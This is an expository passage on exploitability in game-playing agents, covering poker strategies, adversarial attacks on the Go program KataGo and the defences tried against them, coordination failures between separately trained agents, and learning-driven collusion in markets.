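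Davis used this approach to compare CFR and CFR-BR strategies in limit hold'em. The responders were best responses within simplified games of different sizes. Against an unrestricted best response, CFR-BR lost much less than CFR. But it lost more than CFR to weaker responders, including one from a simplified game about twice the size of the one used in training. The better strategy therefore depends on how much computation an opponent can use.

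Response functions can also be used in training. In CFR-f, one player learns by CFR while the other always replies with the response function f. Davis and colleagues prove that if f is a pretty-good response, the score of the learner's average strategy against f approaches the best possible.

Experiments in Leduc poker tested the method with UCT, a tree search that learns a reply by sampling the opponent's strategy. More samples make UCT a stronger responder. Strategies trained against UCT earned more than a near-equilibrium strategy against UCT opponents that used as many samples as in training or fewer. They lost only a little to the near-equilibrium strategy, but UCT opponents with far more samples could exploit them. UCT does not necessarily satisfy the pretty-good condition, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

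### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level but is highly exploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against fixed copies of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attackers could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

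A second attacker, trained against the protected version, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

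An attacker wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946, close to the value of 1 for a program that always resigns. Yet KataGo beats professionals, and the attacker loses to human amateurs.

People had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting these weaknesses, so for years its worst case had little effect on its results. Once the attack was known, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. A weakness that ordinary opponents never find on their own can therefore become a practical problem as soon as someone publishes it.

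KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a later network with 32 search steps. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of gradually combining information from small neighbourhoods. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

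| Defended program | Type of attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Sacrifice of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
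| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo searched for 65,536 steps. But none of the defences stopped new attackers, and the separate attacker in the table used less than 5% of the defender's training computation.

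Defending against a known attack was comparatively easy, so a test that used only the old attackers would have made the defended programs look almost secure.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because training only against its equal may rarely lead a program to explore unusual positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approach an equilibrium, but did not test either in Go.

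### Profit from weak opponents

A strategy with low exploitability may win little from opponents who play badly. Caen and colleagues measured this in Leduc poker with StratFormer, a neural network that tracks an opponent's habits and adapts to them. They first trained it to imitate an equilibrium strategy, then rewarded it for choosing best responses. They put more weight on best responses when the training opponent was more exploitable.

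StratFormer and an equilibrium player each played the same cards against twelve new opponents, in three runs of 3,000 hands. The table shows some of the results, in big blinds per hand.

| Opponent | Opponent's exploitability | Equilibrium player's winnings | StratFormer's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises far too often | 1.26 | 0.018 | 0.839 |
| Loose and aggressive | 0.60 | 0.027 | 0.220 |
| Calls slightly too often | 0.23 | 0.006 | −0.165 |
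| Slightly too passive | 0.15 | 0.041 | −0.016 |
| Equilibrium player | 0.00 | −0.037 | −0.086 |

Against the most exploitable opponent, StratFormer won about two thirds of what a best response would have won, while the equilibrium player won almost nothing. StratFormer won 0.106 more than the equilibrium player on average over the twelve opponents. Most of this gain comes from the opponent in the first row, and without that opponent the average gain falls to 0.041.

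The equilibrium player did poorly partly because of how Caen and colleagues built the opponents. They started from an equilibrium strategy and changed only the probabilities of actions that it already mixed. These actions are all equally good against an equilibrium player, so an opponent loses nothing by using them in the wrong proportions. The equilibrium player's expected winnings are therefore about zero against all twelve opponents, apart from any advantage of the seat. People also make outright mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand, and an equilibrium player would profit from those.

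Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it won only 0.050 less than the equilibrium player when both faced an equilibrium opponent. This is weak evidence of safety, since equilibrium opponents do not try to exploit mistakes. StratFormer's exploitability could be much higher, since an opponent could set up a false pattern and then change it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports gains against flawed players in Kuhn and Leduc poker and competitive results against equilibrium strategies, but these results do not establish how exploitable its player is either.

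Restricted Nash response, an earlier method that Davis describes, is one way to control the risk. The learner trains against an opponent who follows a fixed model of the expected player with probability p and otherwise tries to beat the learner. Setting p to 0 produces an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 produces a best response to the model. Values in between produce a strategy that wins as much as possible against the model for its level of exploitability.

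In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the modelled opponent always plays rock. With p = 1/2, the method plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. This wins an average of 2/3 per round against that opponent and has an exploitability of 1/3. Always playing paper would win 1 per round but has an exploitability of 1. The method therefore achieves most of the possible gain at moderate risk, although the exact trade-off depends on the game.

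### More players and shared interests

With more than two players, a profile with zero utility loss can still leave a player defenceless against a coalition. Suppose three players each name one of the other two. If two players name each other, each receives 1/2 and the third loses 1. Otherwise, all three receive 0. If everyone chooses at random with equal probability, each player expects zero and cannot gain by deviating alone, so all three utility losses are zero. But if two players agree to name each other every time, the third loses 1 in every round, whatever it does.

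When players share interests, strategies from different equilibria may also fail to work together. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game.

This can happen in the earlier game, where each player receives 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose one training run produces a pair of agents that always choose A, and another produces a pair that always choose B. The last row of the table pairs player one from the first run with player two from the second.

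| Player one / player two | Payoff to each | Utility losses |
|---|---|---|
| A / A | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| B / B | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| A / B | 0 | 2 and 1 |

Both agents come from profiles with zero loss, but they earn nothing when paired with each other. Player one could gain 2 by switching to B, and player two could gain 1 by switching to A. The two original pairs also have the same loss, even though the second earns twice as much as the first.

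An equilibrium can also be good for the players and bad for everyone else. Suppose two firms with no production costs choose quantities, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If they compete only once, each produces 1/3 in equilibrium and earns 1/9. If they colluded and each produced 1/4, each would earn 1/8, but either could earn 9/64 by raising its output to 3/8, so each firm's utility loss would be 1/64.

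In a repeated game, that loss can disappear. Suppose both firms produce 1/4 and plan to produce 1/3 forever if either deviates. A firm that deviates gains 1/64 once and loses 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72 in every later period. Deviating is unprofitable if each firm values next-period profit at least 9/17 as much as current profit. The collusive profile then has zero utility loss, although customers pay 1/2 instead of 1/3.

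*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proves that some learners end up colluding in repeated games of this kind. Each firm forms beliefs about its rivals, plays close to a best response and tests its beliefs against what it observes. It also tries new beliefs at random, but less often when it expects high profits. Outcomes that leave one firm with low profits tend not to last, because that firm keeps trying new beliefs.

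If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, then with suitable settings every long-run outcome is an approximate equilibrium in which all firms earn more than the competitive profit. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. The theorem covers only this learning process, but it shows that low utility loss and collusion can occur together even when no firm's algorithm has joint profit as its objective.

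### Measures to report alongside the loss

Some of these problems call for a different measure of deviation. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows for the coordination that is lost when researchers average each agent's strategy separately. A shared source of randomness recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by disobeying. If μ(a) is the probability of the joint action a, player i's possible gain is

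max over φ of Σₐ μ(a) [uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)],

where φ is a rule that replaces each recommended action with an action of the player's choice. In the game with A and B, suppose a coin flip tells both players to choose A or both to choose B. Each earns 1.5 on average, and disobeying always earns nothing, so the possible gain is zero. However, this measure applies only while the players share the coin.

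Pairing agents from separate training runs tests coordination directly. Suppose half of the runs in the same game learn A and the other half learn B. Agents then earn 1.5 on average with their training partners but 0.75 when a random player one meets a random player two, even though the utility losses within each run are zero. As with matches between opponents, the result depends on the choice of partners, so the test should include partners trained by different methods.

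Researchers can also report payoffs next to the losses, which would show that choosing B is better for both players than choosing A. In markets, they should also report the effect on people outside the game. The collusive equilibrium gives the firms 12.5% higher payoffs than the competitive one, but buyers pay a 50% higher price.
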